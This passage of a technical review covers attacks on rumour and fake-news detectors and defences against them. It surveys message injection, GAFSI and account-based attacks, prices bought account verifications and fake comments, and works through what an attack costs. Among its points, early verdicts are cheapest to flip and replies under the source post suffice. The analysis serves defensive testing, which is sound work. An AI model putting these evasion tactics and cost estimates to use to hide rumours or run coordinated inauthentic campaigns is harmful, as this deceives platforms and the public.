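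Position may matter less in a transformer, which can attend to any post in a chain of replies. *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* ranks the replies in three example chains by the attention they received. Replies with a strong stance or emotion ranked highest, and some of them were deep in the chain. An attacker might therefore gain more against such a model from forceful wording than from a particular position. But the evidence is weak, because it covers only three chains and attention is an unreliable measure of influence.

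### The message injection attack

*Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on networks that classify reply trees. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as access to the network's internal values, the ability to change other users' data, or a well-chosen surrogate model. Their attack needs only black-box access. It uses a language model to write messages that stay on the general topic but have little in common with the source post, then adds them to the tree. They tested it against four detectors on three datasets, compared it with three other attacks, and report that it reduced the detectors' performance.

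Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack in their study of a defence called SINCon. They kept the original settings, including the budget of 50 messages per tree, and used GPT-3.5 to write the messages. The attack targets only rumours and stops as soon as the verdict becomes "non-rumour". An attacker without a surrogate would need to see the platform's verdict after each message to know when to stop. If they couldn't see it, they would probably post all 50.

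The attack attaches each message to the post with the highest influence score. This score is calculated by multiplying a post's number of links by that of a neighbouring post, or by its own, and taking the square root. In the original bridge thread, the source post has three links, so it scores √(3 × 3), or 3. Ben's post has two links and scores at most √(2 × 3), or about 2.4. The source post keeps the highest score as long as it has the most links, and each message attached to it adds another link.

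Real trees are mostly wide and shallow, so this rule will usually select the source post. In the four labelled datasets that Cui and Jia examined, 64% to 78% of replies answered the source post directly, and only 6% to 11% of those received an answer. In most threads, the attack therefore amounts to posting up to 50 ordinary replies under the source post, which anyone with enough accounts could do.

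The experiment also provides little evidence about whether choosing a position helps, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their rule with random placement. The damage may come almost entirely from the number and wording of the messages. A tester can separate these effects by adding the same messages in four places: under the source post, under a reply that already has answers, under an unanswered reply, and at the end of the longest chain. If the success rates are similar, position isn't what makes the detector vulnerable.

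Added replies harm Bi-GCN even though it seems to need few of the direct replies it normally receives. Cui and Jia removed increasing shares of the unanswered direct replies from each tree, which make up between 57% and 73% of all replies in the four datasets, and Bi-GCN's accuracy stayed steady or rose slightly. A network that stays accurate when replies are removed can still fail when someone adds replies designed to mislead it, so deleting posts at random is a poor substitute for an attack test.

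The same result suggests an easy experiment: make the detector ignore direct replies that nobody has answered, check the effect on accuracy, and repeat the attack. The attacker's messages would then count only if they were answered, either by real users or by other accounts the attacker controls. If the attacker's own accounts supply the answers, ignoring unanswered replies might make the detector easier to fool. An average Twitter15 thread has only 3.7 direct replies with answers, so a few staged exchanges could outnumber the genuine ones. The test should therefore include hostile accounts that answer one another.

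### What the accuracy figures mean for rumours

Zhang and colleagues attacked Bi-GCN and two other networks: GACL, whose training includes adversarial examples and pairs of similar threads, and GARD, which also learns how the meaning of posts develops through the tree. The table shows the results when the attacker planned the attack on the same type of network as the target. The last column is an estimate.

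| Network and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share of all rumours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, Twitter | 89.8% | 76.0% | 27% |
| Bi-GCN, Weibo | 91.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| GACL, Twitter | 87.5% | 53.5% | 68% |
| GACL, Weibo | 92.0% | 49.3% | 86% |
| GARD, Twitter | 89.2% | 68.5% | 41% |
| GARD, Weibo | 93.1% | 71.9% | 43% |

The attack doesn't alter non-rumours, so the accuracy figures understate its effect if they include them. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they do, but their Twitter results suggest it. Every Twitter accuracy, before and after the attack, is a multiple of 1/480, so the same 480 test threads were probably used both times. Those threads are very unlikely to all be rumours, because the dataset has only 498 rumours and some are needed to train the network.

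Bi-GCN classified 431 of the 480 threads correctly before the attack and 365 afterwards. All 66 new mistakes must be among the rumours. If about half of the threads are rumours, as in the full dataset, there are roughly 241 rumours, and Bi-GCN's new mistakes make up about 27% of them. GACL made 163 new mistakes, or about 68% of the rumours.

An attack success rate would be higher still, because it counts only rumours that the network had detected before the attack. If GACL was equally accurate on rumours and non-rumours, the attack hid about 77% of the detected rumours on Twitter and 94% on Weibo. GACL's accuracy of 49% on Weibo is close to the lowest this attack could produce, though it is also about what guessing would give. If the attack had hidden every rumour and left the non-rumours alone, accuracy would have been about 46%. A tester should report results for rumours separately, because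 the correctly classified non-rumours in a balanced test set limit how far overall accuracy can fall.

GACL did worst on both datasets, even though its training was meant to make it resist noise and adversarial examples. A detector described as adversarially trained therefore still needs testing against the specific attack a team is worried about. Cui and Jia found GACL about as accurate as Bi-GCN on unattacked Weibo and Twitter15 threads, so comparing their accuracy without an attack would not have revealed the difference in robustness either.

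Zhang and colleagues also planned attacks on one type of network, the surrogate, and used them against another. On Weibo, Bi-GCN's accuracy fell to 64.6% when the surrogate was also Bi-GCN, but to 57.8% with GACL and 56.5% with GARD, so an attacker may not need a close copy of the target. GARD was the exception on Weibo, where its accuracy fell to 71.9% when the surrogate was also GARD but stayed at 90% or more with the other two. On Twitter, GARD had no such advantage, and the attack planned on Bi-GCN did the most damage.

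These comparisons are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report the limit of 50 messages but not how many each attack used. If planning stops when the surrogate is fooled, attacks planned on a surrogate that is harder to fool will contain more messages. A difference between surrogates could then reflect the number of messages as well as how well the attack transfers.

### Fifty messages in large and small trees

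Fifty added messages would make up only 4.3% of the enlarged tree in the Twitter data, where the average tree has 1,111 posts, and 5.8% in the Weibo data, where the average is 816. Suppose a detector averaged post scores, with a threshold of 0.5, and the hostile messages scored 0. Fifty messages would then change its verdict on a tree of average size only if the original posts averaged less than about 0.52 on Twitter or 0.53 on Weibo. A network that stops detecting most rumours after fifty messages are added would be far more fragile than this averaging detector.

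But tree sizes vary around these averages. The smallest trees have 10 posts, so fifty added messages would make up 83% of the result. Under the same assumptions, fifty messages would flip any tree of fewer than 50 posts, however clear the original verdict. If the original posts averaged 0.8, they would flip trees of up to 83 posts. The experiment's results may therefore reflect fragile networks, a large number of small trees, or both. Success rates by tree size would show which, but Zhang and colleagues give only totals.

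It is also not entirely certain which Twitter dataset the experiment used. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper that introduced Twitter15 and Twitter16, but their counts match the older collection of 992 threads. Cui and Jia count an average of only 50.2 replies per thread in Twitter15 and 49.1 in Twitter16. If the experiment used those datasets, the attacker could roughly double the length of an average thread.

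Threads of that length are also closer to what a detector would usually process. Cui and Jia examined two collections of more than 200,000 popular posts each. Posts averaged 50.5 replies on Weibo and 82.5 on Twitter, so fifty added messages would make up about half of an average Weibo thread and over a third of an average Twitter thread. The 816-post average in the labelled Weibo data is unusually high.

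Tests would also be more realistic if the trees were cut at the age when the detector normally makes a decision. The average tree covers 1,583 hours of activity in the Twitter data and 2,461 hours in the Weibo data, or about 66 and 103 days. Attacking a complete tree therefore shows whether a rumour can escape detection after two or three months, by which time it has probably done most of its damage. In the first few hours the tree is much smaller, and fifty added messages might outnumber all the others.

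### Training the network to even out influence

One defence, SINCon, trains the network to depend less on the few influential posts that attackers may exploit. For each thread, it ranks the posts by the same influence score that the attack uses, then makes one training copy with the top 10% hidden and another with the bottom 10% hidden.

The network learns to classify the original thread and both copies correctly. An additional penalty encourages it to represent all three in a similar way:

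$$L = -\log \frac{s(G_{\text{top}},G_{\text{low}})+s(G,G_{\text{top}})+s(G,G_{\text{low}})}{N}$$

Here $G$ is the network's vector for the full thread, $G_{\text{top}}$ is its vector with the most influential posts hidden, and $G_{\text{low}}$ is its vector with the least influential posts hidden. The function $s$ is larger when two vectors are more alike. The denominator $N$ is a constant plus the sum of the thread's similarities to the other threads in the same training batch and to their copies. Without $N$, the network could reduce the penalty by giving every thread the same vector. Training that pulls versions of one item together and pushes different items apart is called contrastive learning.

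If the training succeeds, hiding the most influential posts changes the verdict about as little as hiding the least influential ones. The table uses the earlier estimates of the share of rumours lost.

| Network and data | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, SINCon | Rumours lost, normal training | Rumours lost, SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, Twitter | 76.0% | 88.3% | 27% | 4% |
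| Bi-GCN, Weibo | 64.6% | 87.0% | 54% | 8% |
| GACL, Twitter | 53.5% | 82.5% | 68% | 7% |
| GACL, Weibo | 49.3% | 85.4% | 86% | 10% |
| GARD, Twitter | 68.5% | 77.1% | 41% | 22% |
| GARD, Weibo | 71.9% | 82.3% | 43% | 19% |

SINCon raised accuracy under attack in all 18 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, by between 1.4 and 36.1 percentage points, with an average of 16.6. Accuracy on unattacked threads fell by an average of 1.4 points, and by 2.7 at most.

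Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. It loses 1.4 points when there are no attacks and gains 16.6 points when every rumour is under attack. If the effect changes linearly with the share of rumours attacked, the gain offsets the loss once attackers target about 8% of rumours. This assumes that attackers choose rumours at random and that all mistakes are equally serious. A team concerned mainly with a few harmful rumours might accept the loss at a much lower attack rate.

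Zhang and colleagues don't report measuring the posts' influence before and after training, so the gains alone don't prove that more even influence caused them. They compare SINCon with a version that hides random posts, and take SINCon's better results as evidence that influence matters. On Weibo, the attack lowered Bi-GCN's accuracy from 84.3% to 80.2% with random hiding and from 90.9% to 87.0% with SINCon, or about four points in both cases. In this comparison, choosing posts by influence preserved the network's ordinary accuracy but added almost no resistance to the attack.

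Because the source post usually has the most links, its influence score will normally place it among the posts that SINCon hides. The network then learns to classify the thread without the post that states the claim. This could still help Bi-GCN, where direct replies can alter the source post's vector. A team could test this by repeating the training with the source post always visible.

Cui and Jia's training method, RAGCL, follows nearly the opposite principle. It also uses altered copies of each thread, but it never removes the source post and tends to keep replies that have started a discussion, so the network concentrates on the small part of the tree where people answer one another. RAGCL reached 96.2% accuracy on Weibo and 86.7% on Twitter15, compared with 94.2% and 84.4% for Bi-GCN. Cui and Jia didn't test it against attacks. If its accuracy comes from relying on a few discussions,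 an attacker who can join or imitate them might have more influence, so a team that uses RAGCL should test that case first.

SINCon also needs tuning of the settings that control how much weight training gives to the altered copies and to the penalty. The best penalty weight was 100 times higher on Twitter than on Weibo, and very high or low values reduced both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. A team should choose the settings on one set of attacked threads and measure the result on another, or it may overestimate the protection.

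Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attack and the defence use the same influence score, so the network is trained for the positions where this attack is likely to place replies. They acknowledge that SINCon needs testing against other attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker would have a surrogate trained with SINCon and would choose both wording and position by their measured effect on that surrogate, ignoring the number of links. The attacker should also be able to use the whole budget, because enough hostile replies can change the classification even if the network gives every post equal influence.

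## Estimating what an attack costs

An attack that changes 90% of verdicts is a minor threat if it needs thousands of trusted accounts, and a serious one if it needs four new ones. To compare detectors on this basis, a tester can turn the number of hostile posts into a sum of money:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{m}{1-r}\left(\frac{c}{u}+w\right)+q$$

Here $m$ is the number of hostile posts that must be in the thread when the detector classifies it, and $r$ is the share of hostile posts that the platform removes before then. An account costs $c$ and takes part in $u$ attacks before the platform bans it. Writing and posting one reply costs $w$, and planning the attack, including any queries, costs $q$. The formula assumes that each account posts once per thread. If the attack sometimes fails and the attacker can try again with another rumour, the cost per success is the cost of one attack divided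 by the success rate.

The formula can't account for time. The attacker has to post before the detector classifies the thread, and no amount of money can give an account a long history overnight.

### Three kinds of account

Wang and colleagues built a budget into their attack on detectors that classify a news item using the accounts that share it. The simulated attacker controls three kinds of account, which the team picked from real Twitter data by how much news each account had shared.

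| Type of account | News items already shared | Accounts, PolitiFact | Accounts, GossipCop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg (partly automated) | more than 10 | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker (paid person) | more than 20, all real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the costs of the three types of account only as low, moderate and high. Their attacker knows what type of network the detector uses but not its parameters, so it trains on a surrogate model. It uses reinforcement learning to choose which account should share which item. In the main test, the accounts share other news instead of the target, which changes the information about the target that the network derives from neighbouring accounts and items.

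The detectors misclassified more than twice as many fake PolitiFact items when the accounts' shares were planned as when they were random. The misclassification rate rose from 45% to 92% for the detector with a graph convolutional network, from 14% to 33% for the attention network, and from 13% to 28% for GraphSAGE.

Established accounts are less clearly worth their price. Wang and colleagues report that crowd workers do more damage than the same number of bots or cyborgs. But when the attacker could use only one type of account, bots succeeded against the convolutional network 82% of the time on PolitiFact, cyborgs 91% and crowd workers 86%. If those runs used the numbers in the table, 20 crowd workers did about as well as 100 bots, so buying established accounts makes sense only if one costs less than five new ones. Both groups also made 100 shares in total, which suggests that the number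 of shares mattered more than the accounts' history. Against the attention network, bots succeeded 17% of the time and crowd workers 8%.

Wang and colleagues define this indirect attack as one by accounts that have already shared the target, yet the crowd workers had shared only real news. They don't explain how such accounts could then attack a fake item, so their results are a weak basis for pricing a good reputation.

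The number of accounts needed per item depends on how many targets shared the 170 accounts. The paper's formula sets one limit for all 62 PolitiFact targets together. If the experiment did the same, 170 accounts got about 57 items misclassified, or about three accounts per item. Some of those items would have been misclassified without the attack, so the attack used three or four accounts for each additional error. If each target had its own 170 accounts, the attack used 62 times as many accounts in total.

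### How the price rises with the number of sharers

The most useful result for estimating cost comes from a test by Wang and colleagues. They fixed the attacker's resources at 10 crowd workers for PolitiFact and 50 for GossipCop, and grouped the fake items by how many accounts had shared them.

| Sharers | PolitiFact: attention | PolitiFact: convolution | PolitiFact: GraphSAGE | GossipCop: attention | GossipCop: convolution | GossipCop: GraphSAGE |
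|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 or more | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With the same effort, an attacker succeeded 5 to 7 times as often on the least-shared PolitiFact items as on the most-shared ones, and 5 to 11 times as often on GossipCop. For an attacker who doesn't care which fake story gets through, the effort per success is therefore higher on the most-shared items by the same factors. Those items have more than ten times as many sharers as the least-shared ones, and probably many more than that on average, so the effort seems to rise more slowly than the number of sharers.

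An attacker can also save money by targeting items that the detector scored close to its decision threshold. Going by the earlier success rates against the attention network, flipping such an item from PolitiFact cost a little over half as much as flipping any other PolitiFact item. To find these items, the attacker needs the detector's scores or a surrogate model that produces similar ones.

These rates alone are not reliable enough to estimate the cost of an attack. In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) repeated the attack by Wang and colleagues with the same numbers of bots, cyborgs and crowd workers. They also repeated GAFSI, a 2024 attack. The table gives success rates on fake PolitiFact items.

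| Attack | Detector | Original study | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Graph convolution | 92% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention | 33% | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | GraphSAGE | 28% | 35% |
| GAFSI | Bi-GCN | 91% | 19% |

Two of the four results are close to the original results, and the other two are less than a quarter of them. GAFSI had a different budget in its original study, which may explain part of its drop. The drop for the convolutional network is harder to explain, and it changes the cost per success by a factor of more than four. A team that wants to estimate the cost of attacking its own detector will have to run attacks on that detector.

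### Share trees are not out of reach

Wang and colleagues chose not to attack share trees because an attack would need many users and those users would be easy to spot. Later work has mostly answered the first objection.

*A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces General Attack via Fake Social Interaction (GAFSI). The attacker doesn't know how the detector builds its graph, so GAFSI creates fake sharing records that would affect most designs. It uses surrogates to select influential accounts from those the attacker controls, decides which post in the tree each account should share, and copies the new post's text from an existing one. It adds one new post for each person who originally shared the item, so hostile accounts make up half of the total.

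GAFSI raised the share of fake items that Bi-GCN misclassified from 21% to 91% on PolitiFact and from 4% to 63% on GossipCop. If the items Bi-GCN had already missed stayed missed, the attack hid about 89% of the fake PolitiFact items that Bi-GCN had detected and 61% of those on GossipCop. The message injection attack, limited to 50 messages per tree, is further evidence that reply and share trees are vulnerable.

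However, adding posts had little effect by itself. In a separate comparison on PolitiFact, Bi-GCN's error rate was 12% before the attack, 14% when the new posts were empty, 20% when they had random text and 91% when GAFSI chose the text. On GossipCop, the rates were 4%, 12%, 12% and 71%. An attacker who pays to double the size of a tree therefore gets little for the money unless the new posts copy the right text, which requires no extra accounts.

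Choosing carefully where hostile accounts join the thread added less. Zhu and colleagues tested this on UPFD, a group of detectors that represent each post by its author's earlier posts. The convolutional version misclassified 79% of PolitiFact items when every hostile account shared the original item directly, compared with 84% with GAFSI's positions and 37% with random positions. The other two versions were about as vulnerable to random positions as to direct shares. Attackers can therefore skip most of the planning and post directly under the source.

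A tree attack is affordable, but nobody has shown that a large one would go unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues leave a less noticeable attack to future work, and a tree that suddenly doubles in size is an obvious sign for a platform to look for. Zeng and colleagues' best attack, which shares the target and related news from accounts with different levels of influence, made Bi-GCN misclassify only 28% of fake PolitiFact items.

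An attacker may be able to protect a rumour by lowering its rank, without changing the detector's verdict. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, assume that a platform ranks messages by suspicion and removes those at the top, so a rumour survives if enough other messages rank above it. In their attack, AdRumor-RL, the attacker controls 20% of the authors in the detector's training data, which would be roughly 140 to 400 accounts depending on the dataset, and adds links between these accounts and messages. The attacker tries to lower a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when influential rumours rank as more suspicious.

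| Dataset | Score before | Reduction with fewer links | Reduction with more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 58.7 | 2.5 (20 links) | 5.5 (80 links) |
| Twitter | 63.5 | 25.2 (30 links) | 27.3 (60 links) |
| PHEME | 45.1 | 9.7 (30 links) | 10.8 (60 links) |

On Twitter and PHEME, the second 30 links achieved about a tenth of what the first 30 did. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also found that extra accounts helped less and less. An estimate should therefore report results for several budgets, because the average number of links or accounts per success at the largest budget hides how few the first successes needed. Lyu and colleagues attacked messages that the detector had trained on, so their figures probably differ from those for new rumours. *Bots Shield Fake News* (2024), listed in *A Survey of Datasets for Information Diffusion Tasks* (2024), describes another attack on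 detectors that rely on user engagement.

### The price of accounts and replies

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, studies the market that sells these verifications on demand. It uses a year of data from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which the same team built from vendors' listings and which tracks prices on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) reports average prices for the year to July 2025:

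| Platform or country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |

Some purchased verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer also pays for failures, a $0.10 verification with a 21% success rate costs about $0.48 per usable account. The attacker may also need IP addresses that the platform hasn't blocked.

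If all the accounts were new, the 170 in the PolitiFact experiment would cost $17 at these prices, and the 1,600 in the GossipCop experiment would cost $160. The index gives no prices for accounts with a history. New accounts work as well as old ones against Bi-GCN, which uses only the text of posts, but an attacker targeting UPFD needs accounts with a suitable history, because that detector uses the author's earlier posts.

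Such a record may take more time than money to build. The crowd workers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had shared more than 20 real news items. A new account that shared one real story a day would reach that number in three weeks, and software could run a thousand such accounts at once. If a detector also uses account age, the attacker has to prepare in advance. This is a real obstacle for someone reacting to breaking news, but much less of one for a permanent operation.

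Replies were cheap even before language models became good at writing them. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or five cents each. Language models can't save an attacker much money at that price, but they can improve the replies, because software can now fit each one to the thread and keep a conversation going. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that generative AI makes bots more persuasive and harder to spot, and the university mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used it to hold automated conversations. Neither point comes with figures for how the cost of a credible reply has changed.

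A credible reply is also not necessarily effective. In the tests of added replies, comments that a small language model wrote without feedback from the detector did modest damage, while real comments copied from other stories often worked well and required no writing. The attacker's effort goes into finding words that change the detector's score. With a surrogate model, this can be quick. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 0.5 seconds of computing per PolitiFact item for GAFSI and about 52 seconds for the attack by Wang and colleagues. Querying the real system is slower. The strongest rewording attack needed about 15,000 queries against one classifier, which at 50 posts a day would take one account 300 days, or 300 accounts one day.

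### The risk of exposure

Each post also risks getting the account that made it banned. A $10 account costs $1 per attack if the platform bans accounts after an average of ten attacks, and $10 if it bans them after one. Reusing accounts saves money but leaves a pattern, since the same accounts keep appearing in the same threads.

Detectors of coordinated accounts look for such patterns. In *ALETHEIA*, Saeed, King and Huang (2025) represent accounts as a network linked by replies, shares and mentions, and train a graph neural network to find those in influence campaigns. Its average F-score was about 96% on a Russian campaign on Reddit and 98% on five campaigns on X. An account's number of links was among the most informative features.

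A platform shouldn't assume that it would catch 96% of the accounts in a new attack. The training and test accounts on Reddit came from the same campaign, and the labels cover only accounts that the platforms had already caught. The X data contain posts by the campaign accounts but not by ordinary users, who appear only when a campaign account has interacted with them. This probably makes the two groups much easier to tell apart than they would be on the platform. The campaigns also date from 2015 to 2022, before most of the language models that attackers now use.

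Even a very good detector of this kind needs interactions to analyse, and four new accounts that each post one reply have hardly any. Seventy-six accounts under the same post have more, particularly if somebody registered them together or has used them before. The risk of exposure therefore probably rises faster than the number of accounts, although none of these experiments measures that risk.

### An estimate for 10 replies and for 200

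Suppose a platform judges a thread when it has 10 replies and again when it has 200. The platform can't tell which replies are hostile, so they count towards these totals. Every hostile reply among the first ten therefore takes the place of a genuine one. This makes the attack cheaper than adding replies to ten genuine ones, and the right formula is the earlier one for rewritten posts, with $N$ as the total number of replies, $S$ and $a$ as the average scores of genuine and hostile ones, and $t$ as the threshold:

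$$m > \frac{N(S-t)}{S-a}$$

The estimate assumes that the detector averages the scores of the replies, with a threshold of 0.5, and ignores the source post. The attacker uses a new account for every reply and never reuses one. The platform removes some hostile replies before the verdict but no genuine ones, and removed replies don't count towards the total. Planning is free, because the attacker already has a surrogate or a stock of replies that work. The other assumptions vary:

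| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of genuine replies | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score of a hostile reply | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hostile replies removed in time | none | half | 70% |
| Cost of one account | $0.10 | $0.50 | $10 |
| Cost of writing and posting one reply | nothing | $0.05 | $1 |
| **Verdict at 10 replies** | | | |
| Hostile replies that must remain | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Hostile replies posted | 2 | 8 | 24 |
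| Cost | $0.20 | $4.40 | $264 |
| **Verdict at 200 replies** | | | |
| Hostile replies that must remain | 34 | 76 | 134 |
| Hostile replies posted | 34 | 152 | 447 |
| Cost | $3.40 | $84 | $4,917 |

The low account price is the average verification price for X, and the middle one allows for the 21% success rate. The 70% removal rate is Le and colleagues' estimate for their filter against MALCOM's comments. The middle cost of a reply is the 2022 price of a fake comment, which already included the use of an account, so the middle case counts some of the account cost twice. The high prices of $10 for an account with a history and $1 for a person to check each reply are guesses, and a team with better figures can replace them.

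The total cost of an attack ranges from $0.20 to $264 for the early verdict and from about $3 to about $4,900 for the late one. Most of that spread comes from the price of an account, which is a hundred times higher in the high case than in the low one. The strength of the genuine replies and the wording of the hostile ones together account for a factor of about four, and removal for a factor of about three. Attacking the late verdict costs 17 to 19 times as much as attacking the early one in every case, because averaging makes the number of hostile replies needed almost proportional to the length of the thread.

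That ratio depends on the averaging, though. If one reply can decide the verdict, as with some forms of attention or a language model that follows an instruction in a reply, the late attack costs no more than the early one. A tester can replace $m$ with the measured number of hostile replies that changed the verdict at each thread length. MALCOM usually succeeded on GossipCop with 40% as many hostile comments as genuine ones. At that rate, three of the first ten replies or 58 of the first 200 would be hostile, which is between the low and middle cases.

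Even the high estimate for the late verdict is a small sum for a government or a company with a lot to gain. The expense will stop pranksters and people who want to hide hundreds of rumours a day, but a determined attacker is limited more by how many suitable accounts are ready and how many would survive.

### Why early verdicts are the cheapest to change

Platforms want to classify rumours early because a rumour can spread widely before anyone establishes whether it is true. But if a detector classifies a thread after ten replies, each reply has a tenth of the weight, and a few hostile accounts can post several of the ten without forming much of a pattern.

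An attacker who also wrote the source post has a further advantage in timing, because an outsider has to notice the thread and post before the tenth reply arrives. The poster knows when the thread will begin and can have ten accounts reply within the first minute. The detector then has no genuine replies to read, which is the condition in which MALCOM did best. At $0.10 each, the ten accounts cost $1. Ten replies in the first minute would look suspicious under an unknown account's post, but less so under a popular account's.

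The results by number of sharers fit this account but don't prove it. Wang and colleagues compared different stories after they had finished spreading, and a story with five sharers may differ from a popular one in many ways besides its size. A direct test would be to attack the same threads at several ages, with everything else held fixed.

The value of an early success depends on whether the platform checks the thread again. In all three cases above, the smallest successful attack stops working by the twelfth reply if the later replies are genuine. In the middle case, four hostile replies bring the average of ten down to 0.48, and one more genuine reply raises it to 0.51. If the platform checks again at 20 replies, the attacker gains only the time between the two checks. To keep the rumour hidden at every check up to 200, the attacker would have to keep the hostile share above 37.5% throughout,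 which takes as many hostile replies as changing the late verdict. If the platform never rechecks a cleared thread, the attacker needs only the hostile replies that changed the early verdict.

Lowering the threshold for early verdicts makes rumours harder to hide but accurate reports easier to get flagged. With a threshold of 0.3 at ten replies, hiding the rumour in the middle case takes seven hostile replies instead of four. But if an accurate report's genuine replies average 0.2 and hostile ones score 1, getting it flagged takes two hostile replies instead of four. Those two replies can delay the report if the platform only slows the spread of flagged posts until the next check, or get it removed if the platform deletes them.

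Waiting for more replies isn't possible for most threads, because even the popular posts that Cui and Jia collected averaged fewer than 100 replies. A typical thread never reaches 200, so an attacker only has to change its early verdict.

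## Training a classifier to withstand hostile posts

Most threads are too short for genuine replies to protect an early verdict, so the classifier itself must be harder to mislead. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from correctly labelled threads that contain hostile posts. In published tests, this recovers most of the accuracy lost to an attack. But many of these tests use the same attack as the training did, so they provide little evidence of how well the classifier would withstand a different one.

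### How adversarial training works

One round has four steps:

1. Attack the current classifier. For the thread about the Mill Street bridge, a text generator might write a reply that cuts the rumour score from 0.8 to 0.4.
2. Add the reply to the thread and keep the true label, "rumour".
3. Retrain the classifier on attacked and unattacked threads together.
4. Attack the retrained classifier with newly written replies, and start again if they succeed.

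In mathematical terms, training looks for the classifier whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{|A_i|\le b}\ L\big(f_\theta(T_i\cup A_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is a training thread, $y_i$ is its true label and $A_i$ is a set of at most $b$ hostile posts. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier $f_\theta$ gives the true label a low probability. The attacker picks the posts that maximise the loss, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this maximum. Nobody can search every possible reply, so in practice a generator produces a guess at the worst posts, and the classifier learns to resist those.

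In the earlier example of a 20-post thread with an average score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, 13 hostile replies that score 0 flip the verdict. If training raises the score of such replies to 0.4, the attacker needs 61 of them, and if it raises the score to 0.5 or above, no number of replies is enough. But replies in a style that the generator never produced may still score 0, and 13 of those would flip the verdict.

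If the team adds hostile posts only to rumours, the classifier can learn to treat such posts as a sign of a rumour. It will then do very well in the test, but an attacker can get an accurate report flagged by posting the same replies under it. Adding hostile posts to both classes prevents this. However, if every hostile post in training argues for the wrong label, the classifier can learn to take such posts as evidence for the opposite of what they claim. Training threads therefore also need some generated posts that argue for the right label.

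### Two early versions

In *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a detector against a generator that adds a single reply to a thread. The detector encodes all the posts together with a language model, then passes the results through a graph network that learns how much weight to give each link. The generator writes the reply and chooses which post it answers. In one example, the rumour probability ranged from 30% to 70% depending on which post the hostile reply answered.

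The training had three stages. The generator first learned to write plausible replies by predicting the next real reply, while the detector learned to classify threads. The team then froze the detector and trained the generator to shift the detector's prediction for each thread towards the wrong label. Finally, they froze the generator and trained the detector on the attacked threads with their true labels.

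| Dataset | Accuracy before hardening, no attack | Before hardening, one hostile reply | After hardening, one hostile reply | After hardening, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| PHEME | 84.8% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

Threads in these versions of the datasets averaged between 18 and 28 posts, yet a single added reply overturned roughly 24% of the original detector's correct verdicts on Twitter15 and 34% on Twitter16. If the detector had averaged post scores, a reply scoring 0 would have flipped a 28-post rumour only if the thread's average score was below about 0.52. About three quarters of the threads in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are rumours, so a detector that always answered "rumour" would have been more accurate under attack.

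Hardening recovered nearly all of the loss and lowered performance on unattacked threads by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues conclude that the detector can withstand an attacker who knows its internal values. But the generator was trained against the detector before hardening, and the procedure has no fourth stage in which the generator trains against the hardened version. The 92.4% therefore measures resistance to an attack developed against the earlier detector.

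Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *HAT4RD*, took a different route and generated no text at all. Their network turns words into a vector for each post, and post vectors into a vector for the thread. During training, it adds a small disturbance to the word vectors and, separately, to the post vectors:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the disturbance. The network then learns from the original vectors and both disturbed versions. This takes much less work than writing posts, and it covers many small changes at once, including some that don't correspond to any real sentence.

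The table compares HAT4RD with an ordinary BERT classifier under three attacks. The first disturbs the vectors directly. The second, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose which words or characters to replace. The third, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms.

| Classifier and data | No attack | Disturbed vectors | HotFlip | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT4RD, PHEME 2017 | 92.5% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 53.4% |
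| BERT, PHEME 2017 | 86.5% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 42.5% |
| HAT4RD, PHEME 2018 | 93.2% | 83.5% | 74.4% | 61.5% |
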